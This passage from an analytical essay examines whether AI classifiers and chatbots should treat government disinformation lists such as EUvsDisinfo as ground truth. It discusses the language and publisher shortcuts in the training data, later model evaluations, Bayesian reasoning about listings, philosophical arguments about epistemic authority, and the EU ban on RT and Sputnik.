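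This gave them 35,839 articles. They dropped 12,875 that did not come from news outlets, 4,048 that were error messages, login prompts, paywalls or very short texts, and 667 that the rebuttals mentioned as earlier cases. That left 18,249 articles in 42 languages, published between January 2015 and August 2023, of which 59% were labelled disinformation. At the time it was the largest multilingual collection of whole articles for this purpose. A rebuttal usually cites sources on the subject of the story it rebuts, so a model can't do well just by detecting which articles are about Ukraine, as it might if ordinary news had simply been added.

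The researchers checked by hand whether rebuttals linked to disinformation, which would then wrongly receive the trustworthy label. They judged all 350 links in 30 random rebuttals by the sentence around each link. Every suspicious link led to another EUvsDisinfo entry or to a fact-checker such as StopFake. By the rule of three, that suggests that fewer than 1% of links lead to disinformation, though 350 links from only 30 pages are weaker evidence than 350 links picked separately.

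The check supports the trustworthy labels in the sense that the task force did cite those articles with approval, but it doesn't test the disinformation labels. The researchers accepted those from the task force, so any wrong entry like those the Dutch publishers and the Manchester researchers found would go into the training data unchanged.

The paper also excludes pro-Western disinformation, which is fair for a study of Kremlin media but limits what a model can learn. In early 2022 many people shared stories about the "Ghost of Kyiv", a fighter pilot who had supposedly shot down several Russian planes. Ukraine's air force later acknowledged he was a legend. The dataset has no category for such false stories, so training on it would not teach a model to flag them, and could teach it to pass them if they read like the Western and Ukrainian reports in the trustworthy class.

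### The language shortcut

For their experiments, Leite and colleagues kept the 14 languages that had at least 25 articles and in which neither label covered more than 95% of them. This excluded Arabic, one of the five most common languages in the dataset. Of the 14,063 articles that remained, 12,371 were in English or Russian. Only 6% of the English articles were labelled disinformation, compared with 92% of the Russian ones, probably because the task force mostly monitors Russian-language media and cites English sources in its English rebuttals.

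A program that checked only the alphabet could call every Russian article disinformation and every English article trustworthy. It would label 94% of the 6,546 English articles and 92% of the 5,825 Russian ones correctly, or about 93% overall.

Leite and colleagues prevented this from inflating their results by scoring each language separately and then averaging. Among English articles alone, the language is always the same and can't help. They also used macro-F1, a measure that doesn't reward guessing the more common label. It is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the articles given that label that really have it, and recall is the share of the articles with that label that the model found. A program that called every English article trustworthy would be right 94% of the time,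 but its macro-F1 would be only 0.48, the average of 0.97 for "trustworthy" and 0 for "disinformation".

The table compares that kind of guessing with the weakest and strongest of the four models the researchers trained. Naive Bayes is a simple method based on word counts, and mBERT is a multilingual language model that is small by current standards.

| Language | Articles | Share with disinformation label | Macro-F1 from always guessing the commoner label | Naive Bayes | mBERT |
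|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6,546 | 6% | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Russian | 5,825 | 92% | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| German | 313 | 69% | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| French | 292 | 57% | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Spanish | 287 | 85% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Polish | 147 | 30% | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

In English and Russian, Naive Bayes scored about the same as the language rule alone would have. mBERT, which averaged 0.83 over the 14 languages, had clearly learned more than that rule.

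Scoring each language separately stops the shortcut from inflating the score but doesn't remove it from the model. A model that has seen mostly disinformation in Russian may still lean towards that label for any Russian text. The people most likely to suffer are Russian-speaking journalists at independent outlets in exile.

### The publisher shortcut

The articles came from 2,946 publishers. Leite and colleagues count 1,187 publishers of disinformation articles and 1,759 of trustworthy ones. These add up to the total, so no publisher has articles under both labels. A lookup table of publishers' names would therefore reproduce the labels of all 18,249 articles without any information about their claims.

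A few large outlets supply much of the material. Sputnik published 15.7% of the disinformation articles and RT 11.3%, while Reuters published 6.7% of the trustworthy ones and the BBC 6.5%. Even if a model sees only the text, it can often identify the publisher. For example, a Reuters report usually opens with a city and the agency's name in brackets, and other outlets have their own stock phrases and spellings.

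The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested their models on each part after training on the other nine. Every part had the same mix of languages and labels, but articles from the same publisher could appear in several parts. A model tested on Sputnik articles had therefore usually trained on other Sputnik articles. mBERT could have reached 0.89 in English by learning what false stories have in common, how RT and Sputnik write, or some of both.

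More data of the same kind wouldn't help. To learn the difference between a false story and a Sputnik story, a model needs accurate articles from Sputnik and false ones from publishers in the other group. The database can't supply accurate Sputnik articles, because the task force has no reason to log articles it finds accurate.

For sites like the Pravda network's, the publisher is plainly good evidence of disinformation, as a defender of the dataset could point out. But a classifier that has learned to recognise publishers applies much the same rule as a blocklist without making that rule visible, and it may also flag small outlets that happen to write like Sputnik.

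### Testing on unfamiliar publishers

A direct test would train a model on some publishers and test it on others. The nearest evidence comes from *Automated multilingual detection of Pro-Kremlin propaganda in newspapers and Telegram posts* (Solopova, Popescu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 18,229 newspaper articles from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and, as they acknowledged, labelled them by publisher alone. They labelled every article from outlets such as RIA Novosti "pro-Kremlin" and every article from outlets such as the *Guardian* and *Ukrainska Pravda* "pro-Western".

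A model built on BERT, a language model related to mBERT, scored an F1 of 0.92 on new articles from the same outlets. The researchers then tested it on 40 articles in French, a language it had not trained on. Half came from RT's French edition, and the other half were pro-Western articles from French newspapers and a broadcaster. The model labeled 19 of the 20 pro-Western articles pro-Kremlin. On short Telegram posts, its F1 was 0.58, and it wrongly flagged 5,770 of 14,525 posts. Adding Telegram posts to the training data brought the score back to about 0.9. In both failures, the language or the type of text changed along with the publisher, so the results don't show how much the change of publisher mattered. But a developer who releases such a tool will face all of these changes at once.

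Solopova and colleagues also looked at which words a simpler model relied on, drawing partly on a glossary of preferred terms from Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council. The best single sign of a pro-Western article was the phrase "in Ukraine", where Russian outlets write "on Ukraine", which suggests a territory rather than a country. "Special operation" pointed to pro-Kremlin outlets, while "war crimes", "victims" and "children" pointed to Western ones.

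These words are good clues to which side a writer is on, but a correct weather forecast from a Russian state agency would also contain "on Ukraine". In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its army, and some outlets that opposed the war then wrote "special operation" to avoid prosecution. A model that relied on such words would treat their wording as a sign of propaganda.

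*PCoT* reports another test, which covered new publishers, new subjects and a later period. Researchers trained BERT on about 40,000 texts from three older datasets, mostly about Covid-19 and politics, and tested it on English articles from 2024 onwards. Its F1 for the disinformation label was 0.485. Disinformation made up 29% of those articles, so flagging every article would have scored 0.45.

### Is the publisher a fair stand-in for the article?

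Labeling articles by publisher would do little harm if nearly everything from listed outlets were false and nearly everything else were true, but researchers who rated articles one at a time found nothing close to this. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (2017) describes how five BuzzFeed journalists checked, claim by claim, every post by nine American publishers over seven weekdays in September 2016. They soon stopped sorting stories into fake and real, because hardly any fake story was entirely false and hardly any real one was flawless. Of 232 posts by the partisan site Right Wing News, they rated 121 mostly true, 82 a mixture and 25 mostly false. They rated none of ABC News's 95 posts mostly false. Readers would have been right to trust ABC more, but labeling everything from Right Wing News "false" would have been wrong for more than half its posts.

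Park, Mergerson and colleagues, in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* (2023), compared publishers' credibility ratings with the accuracy of individual articles. A team with expertise in journalism rated the accuracy of 1,000 American political articles, half from publishers that NewsGuard rated credible and half from ones it did not. Agreement between the publisher's rating and the article's was "almost the same as flipping a coin", although publishers' political leanings were a decent guide to those of their articles. A classifier trained on publisher ratings could therefore become good at detecting an outlet's politics while learning very little about accuracy.

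Both studies concern American partisan media, whose articles often present facts with a heavy slant. Covert sites that exist to launder invented stories may be much more uniform. EUvsDisinfo is also a list of claims, so its disinformation labels should match individual articles better than NewsGuard's ratings did. Its weakness is in the contrast between classes, because Sputnik and RT never appear in the other class.

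The choice of list also changes what researchers find. In *Higher Ground?*, Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020) collected five lists of fake news sites compiled by academics, journalists and fact-checkers, which together named 1,884 sites. About half of the sites were on only one list, and 5.7% were on all five, even though some of the compilers had copied from others. The researchers used each list to measure what share of tweets about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton linked to fake news during the 2016 campaign. The share ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on the list and how strictly they applied it. Most of the difference came from sites with a mixed record of accuracy, which some lists included and others left out.

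Other results barely depended on the list. With each list, the share of fake news rose during the general election campaign, and the researchers reached the same conclusions about which topics fake news sites emphasised more than traditional ones. Researchers can therefore probably use an imperfect list to find out whether something is growing, but officials should be much more careful about using one to estimate how much of it there is. The same caution applies to anyone who treats the number of articles a classifier flags as a measure of propaganda.

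### Language models that never trained on the labels

In more recent work, researchers mostly ask a large language model whether an article is disinformation, without first training it on the list's labels, and use the list only to score the answers. Such a model can't have learned the dataset's shortcuts from those labels, although it may recognise RT's style from its general training.

*PCoT* evaluates models partly against EUvsDisinfo's labels for 359 English articles from 2024 onwards, 118 of which were labelled disinformation. Its method prompts a model to look for persuasion strategies, such as attacks on someone's reputation, oversimplification or loaded wording, and then to use that analysis to decide whether the article is disinformation. This raised the average F1 from 0.71 to 0.82 across five models and five datasets.

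The gain depended heavily on tone. The F1 was 0.85 on texts where the model had found at least one persuasion strategy and 0.39 on texts where it had found none. Part of the drop occurred because disinformation was rarer among the plain texts (roughly one in eight, by the paper's averages), and rare categories produce lower F1 scores. Even so, a false statement in a dry style evidently has a good chance of going undetected. An accurate but angry opinion piece risks being wrongly flagged, since the models also found persuasion in 72% of the credible texts.

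Work by Modzelewski and colleagues lets us compare the list's labels with independent ones. For their MALINT dataset, people labeled 1,600 English articles without seeing how the project rated each source. Two people judged each article separately and agreed on 85% of the articles before any discussion. The researchers then ran five models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, on samples of these articles and of the EUvsDisinfo articles from *PCoT*.

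With ordinary prompts, the models' F1 averaged 0.82 against the human labels and 0.75 against the list's. When the researchers had the models analyse each article for malicious intent before deciding, the average rose to 0.86 on both. The gain was about two and a half times as large on the list's labels, perhaps partly because there was more room to improve. Another reason may be the kinds of intent the models had to look for, which included undermining international alliances, for example by portraying NATO as an aggressor. This is close to the task force's own test of whether a story spreads a key pro-Kremlin message. A model prompted to consider whom a story serves will match EUvsDisinfo's labels more often, whether or not it has become better at spotting falsehoods.

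The researchers also tested articles linked to EUvsDisinfo in six other languages. Scores with ordinary prompts ranged from 0.61 in French to 0.79 in German. With the intent step, they rose to between 0.74 in Russian and 0.91 in German. About half of these articles had the disinformation label. If that was true in each language, a rule that flagged everything would have scored about 0.66, which is better than the ordinary prompts did in French or Russian.

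### Judging pages one at a time

In the most demanding test so far, published in *SWARM* in September 2026, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues judged pages by their content rather than by the list's labels or the publisher's reputation. They turned 20 recurring pro-Kremlin storylines into yes-or-no questions, such as whether sanctions against Russia mainly harm the EU. In January 2024 they searched for these subjects in nine languages on Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo. Two people read each page in a sample of the results and decided whether it supported the storyline, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 2,183 pages, 388 supported one of the storylines.

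The researchers checked how well a blocklist would have found those 388 pages. They merged four public collections of Russian propaganda sites, including one from the Sheffield dataset, and flagged every page from a listed domain. This caught 137 of the 388, or 35%. More than half of the flagged pages did not support the storyline, though they may have supported another, since the readers judged each page on only one question. The share of supporting pages caught ranged from 4% in German to 69% in Russian.

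The classifier missed 251 pages, of which 173 were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions were failing to hurt Russia and were hurting Europe instead.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the source is not a usable proxy for the content, and the figures support that conclusion. But whether the *taz* commentary was a failure of the blocklist depends on what the blocklist is for. The readers judged whether a text supported a storyline, not whether it was true. Some of the storylines are matters of opinion, such as whether European foreign policy has double standards, and a newspaper may reasonably publish an argument for either answer. A developer trying to stop falsehoods would not want to block that commentary, but someone measuring how far the Kremlin's arguments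 spread would want to count it.

Three classifiers trained on the human labels scored an F1 of 0.47 to 0.51 for finding supporting pages, only slightly better than the blocklist's 0.39. The researchers mainly blame the small number of examples. Developers therefore have to choose between thousands of labelled articles from EUvsDisinfo, which have built-in shortcuts, and a few hundred good ones from careful readers. Large language models that had not been trained on the labels scored from 0.62 to 0.73, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.4, so developers probably have even less need to train a classifier on a government list, though the need was real when Leite and colleagues built theirs.

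The smaller language models tended to treat a page that discussed a storyline as one that supported it. The human readers made the same mistake, and when two of them disagreed, the third sided with "does not support" 62% of the time. Readers often disagreed on questions of judgement, such as whether the Russian economy is stable (25% of pages), and rarely on concrete ones, such as whether gay soldiers make Ukraine's army weak (4%). Confusion between reporting a claim and endorsing it also put *De Gelderlander* on the EU's list. This confusion is also partly present in the project's own instructions, which count a page as supporting a storyline if it quotes Russian officials without context or counterargument.

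### What a high score is worth

A classifier with a macro-F1 of 0.89 against EUvsDisinfo labels usually sorts English articles from familiar outlets the way the task force's pages did. To show that it detects falsehood, a developer would need accurate and false articles from both listed and unlisted outlets, and people to check the claims without knowing where they came from. If the model flagged accurate Sputnik reports about as often as false ones, it would have learned to recognize the publisher. Tonneau and colleagues advise correcting for a classifier's errors when using it to estimate how much propaganda search engines show, rather than treating its output as ground truth.

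A model that agrees with the list is still useful to the people who make it. The task force can't read everything that pro-Kremlin media publish, and the model could help its staff decide what to read first by picking out articles that resemble past cases. Someone would read each article before listing it, so a false alarm would waste a few minutes. A false alarm does far more harm when a platform uses the same model to remove articles automatically.

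## How much should a listing change belief in a claim?

Someone who learns that a government has listed a claim as disinformation should usually become more doubtful of it. How much more depends on how common false claims of that kind are, how often the government lists them, and how often it wrongly lists true ones. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines these three rates. Because the rates can differ by subject, the same list can justify near-certainty that a claim is false on one subject and very little confidence on another.

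### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

In words, the probability that a listed claim is false is the share of all claims that are both false and listed, divided by the share that are listed. In symbols, let F mean that a claim is false, T that it is true, and L that it is on the list:

P(F | L) = P(L | F) × P(F) / [P(L | F) × P(F) + P(L | T) × P(T)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(F) is the base rate, the share of all claims of this kind, listed or not, that are false.

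Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 claims about a war are circulating, 30% of them are false, and a list includes 40% of the false claims and 1% of the true ones. The list then contains 120 of the 300 false claims and 7 of the 700 true ones, so a listing raises the probability that a claim is false from 30% to about 94% (120/127). Of the 873 claims not on the list, 180 are false, so a claim's absence from the list lowers that probability only from 30% to about 21%.

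How much a listing should change belief in a claim depends only on the ratio between the two listing rates. Here the list includes 40% of false claims and 1% of true ones, so a listing multiplies the odds of falsehood by 40. A much smaller list that included 4% of false claims and 0.1% of true ones would have the same ratio, and a listed claim would still have a 94% chance of being false. But about 29% of the claims it left out would also be false, so a claim's absence from it would be almost no evidence that the claim is true. EUvsDisinfo is probably closer to this smaller list, since its staff call their cases a tiny fraction of the whole.

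### Where the dispute is

Now take a subject on which most claims are true but many embarrass the list-maker's side, such as newspaper reports of corruption in an allied army. Suppose only 3% of the claims are false. The list still catches 40% of those, but it also wrongly includes 5% of the true ones, because its compilers are suspicious of any story that suits the enemy. Out of 10,000 claims, the list contains 120 of the 300 false ones and 485 of the 9,700 true ones, so a listed claim has only about a 20% chance of being false.

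The listing still raises the probability that the claim is false from 3% to 20%, which gives a reader good reason to check the story more closely. But a chatbot that called every listed claim false would be wrong four times out of five. The lower base rate and the higher rate of wrong entries both contribute to this. With only the lower base rate, 55% of listed claims would be false, and with only the higher rate of wrong entries, 77% would be.

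A list can have this weakness and still be accurate on average. Suppose a list covers 20,000 claims, a tenth of them on the contested subject and the rest like those in the first example. It would have about 2,400 entries, 91% of them false claims. Only 121 entries would be on the contested subject, but 97 of those would be true. A random audit of 300 entries would include only about 15 of the contested ones. Yet people probably ask chatbots about disputed claims more often than about stories that hardly anyone believes.

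The real rates are unknown for every government list. A developer who uses EUvsDisinfo to learn whether a claim is false should also count it as an error when the task force lists a true story only for being partial, even though the task force would not count it as one.

### Several lists with the same entry

Agreement from other bodies can greatly strengthen the case against a claim, depending on how independently they reached their verdicts. On the contested subject, one listing multiplied the odds that the claim was false by 8, bringing the probability to 20%. A second, equally accurate list that reached its verdict independently would raise this to 66%, and a third to 94%. If the second and third lists had copied the first, the probability would still be 20%.

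The philosopher Alvin Goldman proved in *Experts* (2001) that a second expert's agreement adds support to the first's opinion only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no support to the guru's opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is. The same is true of someone who copies only some of the guru's opinions, as long as the choice of which to copy is unrelated to whether they are true.

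A second agency's listing adds some evidence if the agency checks entries before copying them. If it repeated 90% of the first agency's correct entries but only 45% of the wrong ones, its agreement would double the odds that an entry is correct, and the probability in the contested case would rise from 20% to 33%. Goldman also warns against assuming that experts are independent when nothing is known about how they reached their views, because people in the same field often rely on the same sources.

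Lists of unreliable websites often copy from one another, as did some of the fake news lists that Bozarth, Saraf and Budak compared. Chatbots are badly equipped to notice copying, given how easily repetition swayed the models that Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested, so they could mistake one EU listing reported on six news sites for six confirmations. Likewise, when the hundreds of sites in the Pravda network all carry the same article, they count as one source.

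### Pre-emption

Under Bayes' rule, a listing is one piece of evidence among others. Another view is that a good enough authority should settle the matter. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's order replaces the reasons people would otherwise weigh for themselves, which he called pre-emption. For example, a driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the risk of a fine against being late for work.

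Linda Zagzebski, an American philosopher of knowledge and religion, extended the idea to belief in a 2012 book. In her account, an authority's belief is "a reason for me to believe p that replaces my other reasons", where p is any statement. The believer still has the other reasons but no longer uses them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book, quotes a further condition called content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed the opposite, the believer would have had reason to believe that too.

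Treating a list as ground truth meets both conditions. The label decides the outcome, whatever other evidence the system has. If someone swapped the labels, the same training would push a classifier towards the opposite answer.

In Zagzebski's account, the believer must first judge conscientiously that the authority is more likely to be right than she is. When a company builds a list into a chatbot, the company makes that judgement instead, and the people who rely on the answers may not know that the list exists.

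Wright (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues*, argues that Raz's case for political authority doesn't carry over from action to belief. Under Singapore's law on online falsehoods, for example, a platform that receives a minister's order has to post the correction notice even if its staff think the minister is mistaken. The order gives them a legal reason to post the correction, but not the same kind of reason to believe it. Whether governments have the authority to make such rulings is a separate, political question.

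### The case for always following the list

Raz's main argument concerns track records, and it can be restated for a chatbot and a list:

1. The chatbot should be right as often as possible.
2. On some range of claims, the list is right more often than the chatbot is on its own.
3. The chatbot has no other information that would show when the list is wrong.
4. So whenever the chatbot overrules the list, it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one.
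5. The chatbot therefore does best by following the list every time.

Some invented numbers show how strong this argument is. Suppose the list is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims, the chatbot is right on 700, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on about 340 claims, and the list would be right on about 270 of those. If the chatbot overruled the list in 100 of these disagreements, chosen at random, it would correct about 21 mistakes and introduce about 79. It would then be right on about 840 claims, compared with 900 if it had always followed the list.

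Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and subjects predict the next flash. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People try to outguess the light, choosing green on about 75% of the trials. If their guesses are unrelated to the actual flashes, they are right only 62.5% of the time.

### The total-evidence objection

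The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks that people should always weigh an expert's word together with their other evidence. One of her objections in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) is to step 3. She argues that it would be better to follow the authority except when its verdict is highly doubtful. In the example above, suppose the chatbot has strong evidence of its own, such as the full text of an interview, in 40 disagreements and is right in 30 of them. If it overrules the list only in those 40 cases, it corrects 30 mistakes, introduces 10 and scores 920, which is more than either the list or the chatbot that overrules at random.

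The rats do so well because the flashes give them no clue about what comes next, but claims in the news usually come with clues. A chatbot can often read the original article, and someone who could read the Dutch articles would have noticed the errors in their listings.

Zagzebski accepts that an authority can lose its standing. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient may reasonably conclude that the doctor is not an authority on health. Lackey replies that the patient can see the instruction is absurd only by using other knowledge, which pre-emption requires the patient to set aside. This seems right, because an AI system could recognise an absurd listing only by comparing the list with other evidence.

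Authorities may also contradict each other. A chatbot that treated both the EU and the Russian Foreign Ministry as authorities could settle a disagreement between them only by weighing the evidence for each side's claim.

Another defence of pre-emption concerns suspending judgement. The philosopher Arnon Keren, who agrees with much of Zagzebski's account, pointed out that a person who disagrees with an expert can decline to believe either side, which gives up the chance of being right but avoids the risk of being wrong. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) answers that the expert can suspend judgement too, so the person should believe when the expert believes and withhold when the expert withholds. This works for a doctor who can say that the tests were inconclusive, but it works poorly for EUvsDisinfo, whose entries have no field to mark a story as unproven. A system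 that pre-empted its own judgement in favour of the database would treat unproven and disproven stories alike.

Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, points out that pre-emption can also cause trouble when the authority and the believer agree. A chatbot may know from investigators and a Dutch court that the missile that hit flight MH17 came from Russia. If it had let the *De Gelderlander* entry replace those reasons, it would have had nothing left to support its belief after the task force deleted the entry. Lackey warns more generally that people who stop collecting evidence because they trust an authority have little to fall back on if they lose that trust. A developer who copied only the labels from the database would have this problem after a retraction, but one who also kept the articles and rebuttals could judge them again.

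Pre-emption is easiest to defend when people can't be trusted to weigh the evidence themselves. Lackey gives the example of someone who is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If that person treated the colleague's view as one more piece of evidence, their own prejudices would affect how they weighed it. A chatbot has a similar problem in a data void, where most of the pages it finds may come from the people who invented the story. Ignoring everything from the Pravda network is probably safer than asking the chatbot to judge each article. That is a reason to disregard what the network publishes, but it doesn't make every claim on its sites false.

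Lackey's alternative is to treat experts as advisers. Jurors, for example, hear experts from both sides and aren't told that one expert's testimony settles the case. An adviser also has to be able to explain the advice. Lackey imagines Matilda, a cancer specialist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer because a competent colleague told her so. Matilda hasn't seen the test results and can't answer his questions. A chatbot that has the label "disinformation" but not the rebuttal is in much the same position when a user asks what is wrong with the story.

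In practice, the two sides differ less than they seem to. Lackey notes that someone could follow an authority every time without pre-empting other evidence, because the authority's word always outweighed it. A developer who gave a list enormous weight on, say, invented quotations would get nearly the same answers as one who treated it as decisive. Their answers would differ only if a recording turned up of the person saying the words.

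### Coady and Levy on official accounts

The philosophers Neil Levy and David Coady have argued since 2007 about a similar question, whether it is rational to accept a theory that contradicts the official account of an event. Levy (2007), in *Radically Socialized Knowledge and Conspiracy Theories*, holds that it almost never is when the account comes from the relevant epistemic authorities, meaning the people and institutions best placed to know. This is because knowledge depends on many people who check each other's work, and those who reject that network lose the means to test their own theory. Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, adds that lay people who investigate expert subjects are less likely to reach the truth than those who accept expert testimony, although they may understand the subject better.

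Coady has less confidence in the institutions. In *Are Conspiracy Theorists Irrational?*, he concedes that it might almost always be rational to believe official stories in an ideal society, but adds that this "is not our society" and that such a society has probably never existed. He argues that, on the best definitions of the term, conspiracy theorists don't deserve their reputation for irrationality. He and Levy have not come much closer since. In *Reply to Neil Levy's 'Is Conspiracy Theorising Irrational'*, Coady complained that Levy had wrongly credited him with a solution to a problem he didn't think existed.

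Neither Levy nor *Expertise and conspiracy theories* defends believing a statement merely because a government made it. Levy would defer to an institution only if the other institutions of civil society accept that it is the one to defer to. *Expertise and conspiracy theories* warns that people easily mistake a position of authority for expertise, and cites Levy as a philosopher who has made this mistake. The distinction matters for lists because an agency can be an expert on some subjects and not on others. VIGINUM is well placed to find out who runs a network of websites, but a diplomatic service has no special expertise in whether American weapons prolong a war.

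Levy's test gives a mixed result for EUvsDisinfo. Most EU governments wanted to keep it, and many researchers rely on it, but the Dutch parliament voted to press for its abolition. Russian institutions would presumably approve the Russian ministry's list, because few of those that might object are free to do so. Goldman's point about followers applies here, since approval is little evidence of accuracy if an institution would have approved an inaccurate list too.

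Hayward (2023), in *The Applied Epistemology of Official Stories*, gives a reason to be more careful with disputed listings. People accept most official statements without complaint, so when a substantial group seriously challenges one, they may have noticed something wrong with it. It would then be a mistake to trust the disputed statement because of all the undisputed ones. Similarly, in the invented figures above, the list was right 91% of the time overall but only 20% of the time on the contested subject.

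But a challenge is evidence against a listing only if the challenger would have been less likely to object if the listing were correct. Moscow objects to European findings whether or not they are accurate, as it did over MH17, so its objections are very weak evidence. A complaint from a regional Dutch newspaper that rarely quarrels with the EU is much stronger evidence. Hayward's case study concerns Syria and is heavily disputed, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

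Levy goes further in a later book, arguing that people who uncritically believe the authorities in their own community are rational, even when the evidence is against them. Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, object that this makes it too easy to count as rational. They take up Levy's example of nineteenth-century explorers who rejected life-saving advice on diet from indigenous people. The explorers routinely relied on other people's knowledge, but only within their own group. A chatbot that trusted only its home government's list would have the same weakness.

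Simpson and Handfield agree with Levy that improving the information people receive does more good than teaching them to think critically. But they point out that somebody has to judge which information is good, and that this requires people who don't simply defer to others. The history of EUvsDisinfo supports this point, because Dutch journalists and Manchester academics found its errors by reading the articles themselves.

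### How a novice can judge a list-maker

Few users or developers can investigate a story about the Ukrainian army themselves. Goldman asks how such a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust, and he identifies five kinds of evidence. The table applies them to a list-maker.

| Goldman's evidence | What to look for in a list-maker | EUvsDisinfo |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Reasons and sources for each entry, and replies to the other side's best evidence | Rebuttals with links, though the GeenStijl entry overlooked the article's own sources |
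| Agreement from other experts | Bodies that reached the same verdict through their own work | Varies by entry; strong for MH17, where investigators and a court reached their own conclusions |
| Appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts | Academic reviews and outside audits | Mixed; Hutchings and Tolz found distorted entries, while EU DisinfoLab called the work necessary |
| Interests and biases | Whether the issuer gains from the verdict | A clear interest, since the unit also promotes EU policies |
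| Track record | How often earlier entries proved right | Nobody has measured it |

An expert's arguments can help even a novice who can't follow all of them. If one side answers every objection and the other keeps ignoring the strongest ones, the novice has some reason to trust the side that answers. Goldman warns that a fast, polished reply is a poor sign of expertise, because people can learn to debate well without knowing much. The same applies to chatbots, which can write a fluent rebuttal of almost anything.

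On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A funder's interest doesn't make a favourable conclusion false, but it makes that conclusion weaker evidence. Similarly, when an Indian government unit calls a criticism of the government fake, the verdict is weak evidence by itself because one would expect it. If the same unit called a flattering story about the government fake, that would be much more convincing.

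Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence, and he explains how a novice can check one. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day could see the answer. Some political claims become checkable in the same way. In early 2022 Russian officials denied that they planned to invade Ukraine, and on 24 February everyone could see that the denials had been false. A developer could collect old entries on matters that later became clear and count how many were right. The result would probably overstate the list's accuracy, because claims that later become clear may have been easier to judge when they were listed.

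### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false only by its source. Two examples are "RT reported it, so it is false" and "the EU listed it, so the listing is propaganda". Yet RT's 2024 article about deaths on the Tisza river gave the correct number, and many EUvsDisinfo entries prove their case with public documents.

Information about the source is still good evidence when the only reason to believe a claim is that someone said it. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the colour and make of each passing car. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. That discovery removes your reason to believe that a red car went past, but it isn't evidence that none did.

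By Bayes' rule, a report should not change belief in a story if the source would be equally likely to publish it whether it was true or false. The report should lower belief only if the source is more likely to publish the story when it is false. That may be the case for a site that exists to pass off invented stories as news, at least for dramatic stories that no one else has reported. It is much less likely for RT's football results, or for its reports of what a Ukrainian official told Bloomberg. Once there is independent evidence, such as a recording or a court's findings, the original source hardly matters.

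### Two Soviet stories

On 5 May 1960, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that Soviet forces had shot down an American aircraft on a hostile mission, and state media carried the story. The American government replied that a weather research plane had probably strayed off course after its pilot had oxygen trouble. If Washington had kept a disinformation list and put the Soviet story on it, how much should that have changed anyone's belief in the story?

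A listing should have changed belief in the Soviet story very little, because the flights were secret and the government would have denied a real one almost as readily as an imaginary one. Suppose someone gave the story a 50% chance of being true, and thought the government was certain to list it if it was false and 90% likely to list it if it was true. The listing would raise the probability that the story was false only from 50% to 53%. Two days later, Khrushchev revealed that the Soviet Union had the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive. If that evidence was 100 times more likely on the Soviet account than on the American one, the probability that the Soviet story was false would drop to about 1%. A system that deferred to the list over its own judgement would have kept repeating the weather story until Washington withdrew it.

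In October 1985 the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* claimed that American military scientists had created the AIDS virus. Once again Soviet media had made an accusation about American secrets, and Washington denied it, as it would have whether or not it was true. This time the story was false. Virologists, including some Soviet ones, rejected it, and geneticists later traced the virus to chimpanzees in central Africa. Readers could not have worked out which of the two stories to believe from their Soviet origin or the American denials. They needed the evidence of the captured pilot in the first case and the genetics of the virus in the second.

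## Does a government have the authority to settle what an AI system says is false?

A government can have the right to stop a company distributing an outlet's work without having the authority to decide whether the work is true. Criminal convictions have a similar limit. In 1975 an English jury convicted six men of the Birmingham pub bombings, which gave the state the right to imprison them but did not oblige anyone else to believe they were guilty. Journalists kept arguing that the men were innocent, and in 1991 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. Until then, an encyclopedia could lawfully have reported the convictions without saying that the men had planted the bombs.

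The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik restricts their distribution, and it very probably applies to chatbots. A company that obeys it still has to decide for itself whether a particular RT story is true.

### The ban on RT and Sputnik

On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/350* (2022), which added an article to the EU's existing sanctions against Russia. The article forbids "operators" to broadcast anything by the outlets named in an annex, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" its broadcast, whether by cable, satellite, internet providers, video platforms, apps or other means. It also suspends the outlets' broadcasting licences and distribution contracts. The annex originally listed six outlets: RT's English, British,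 German, French and Spanish services, and Sputnik.

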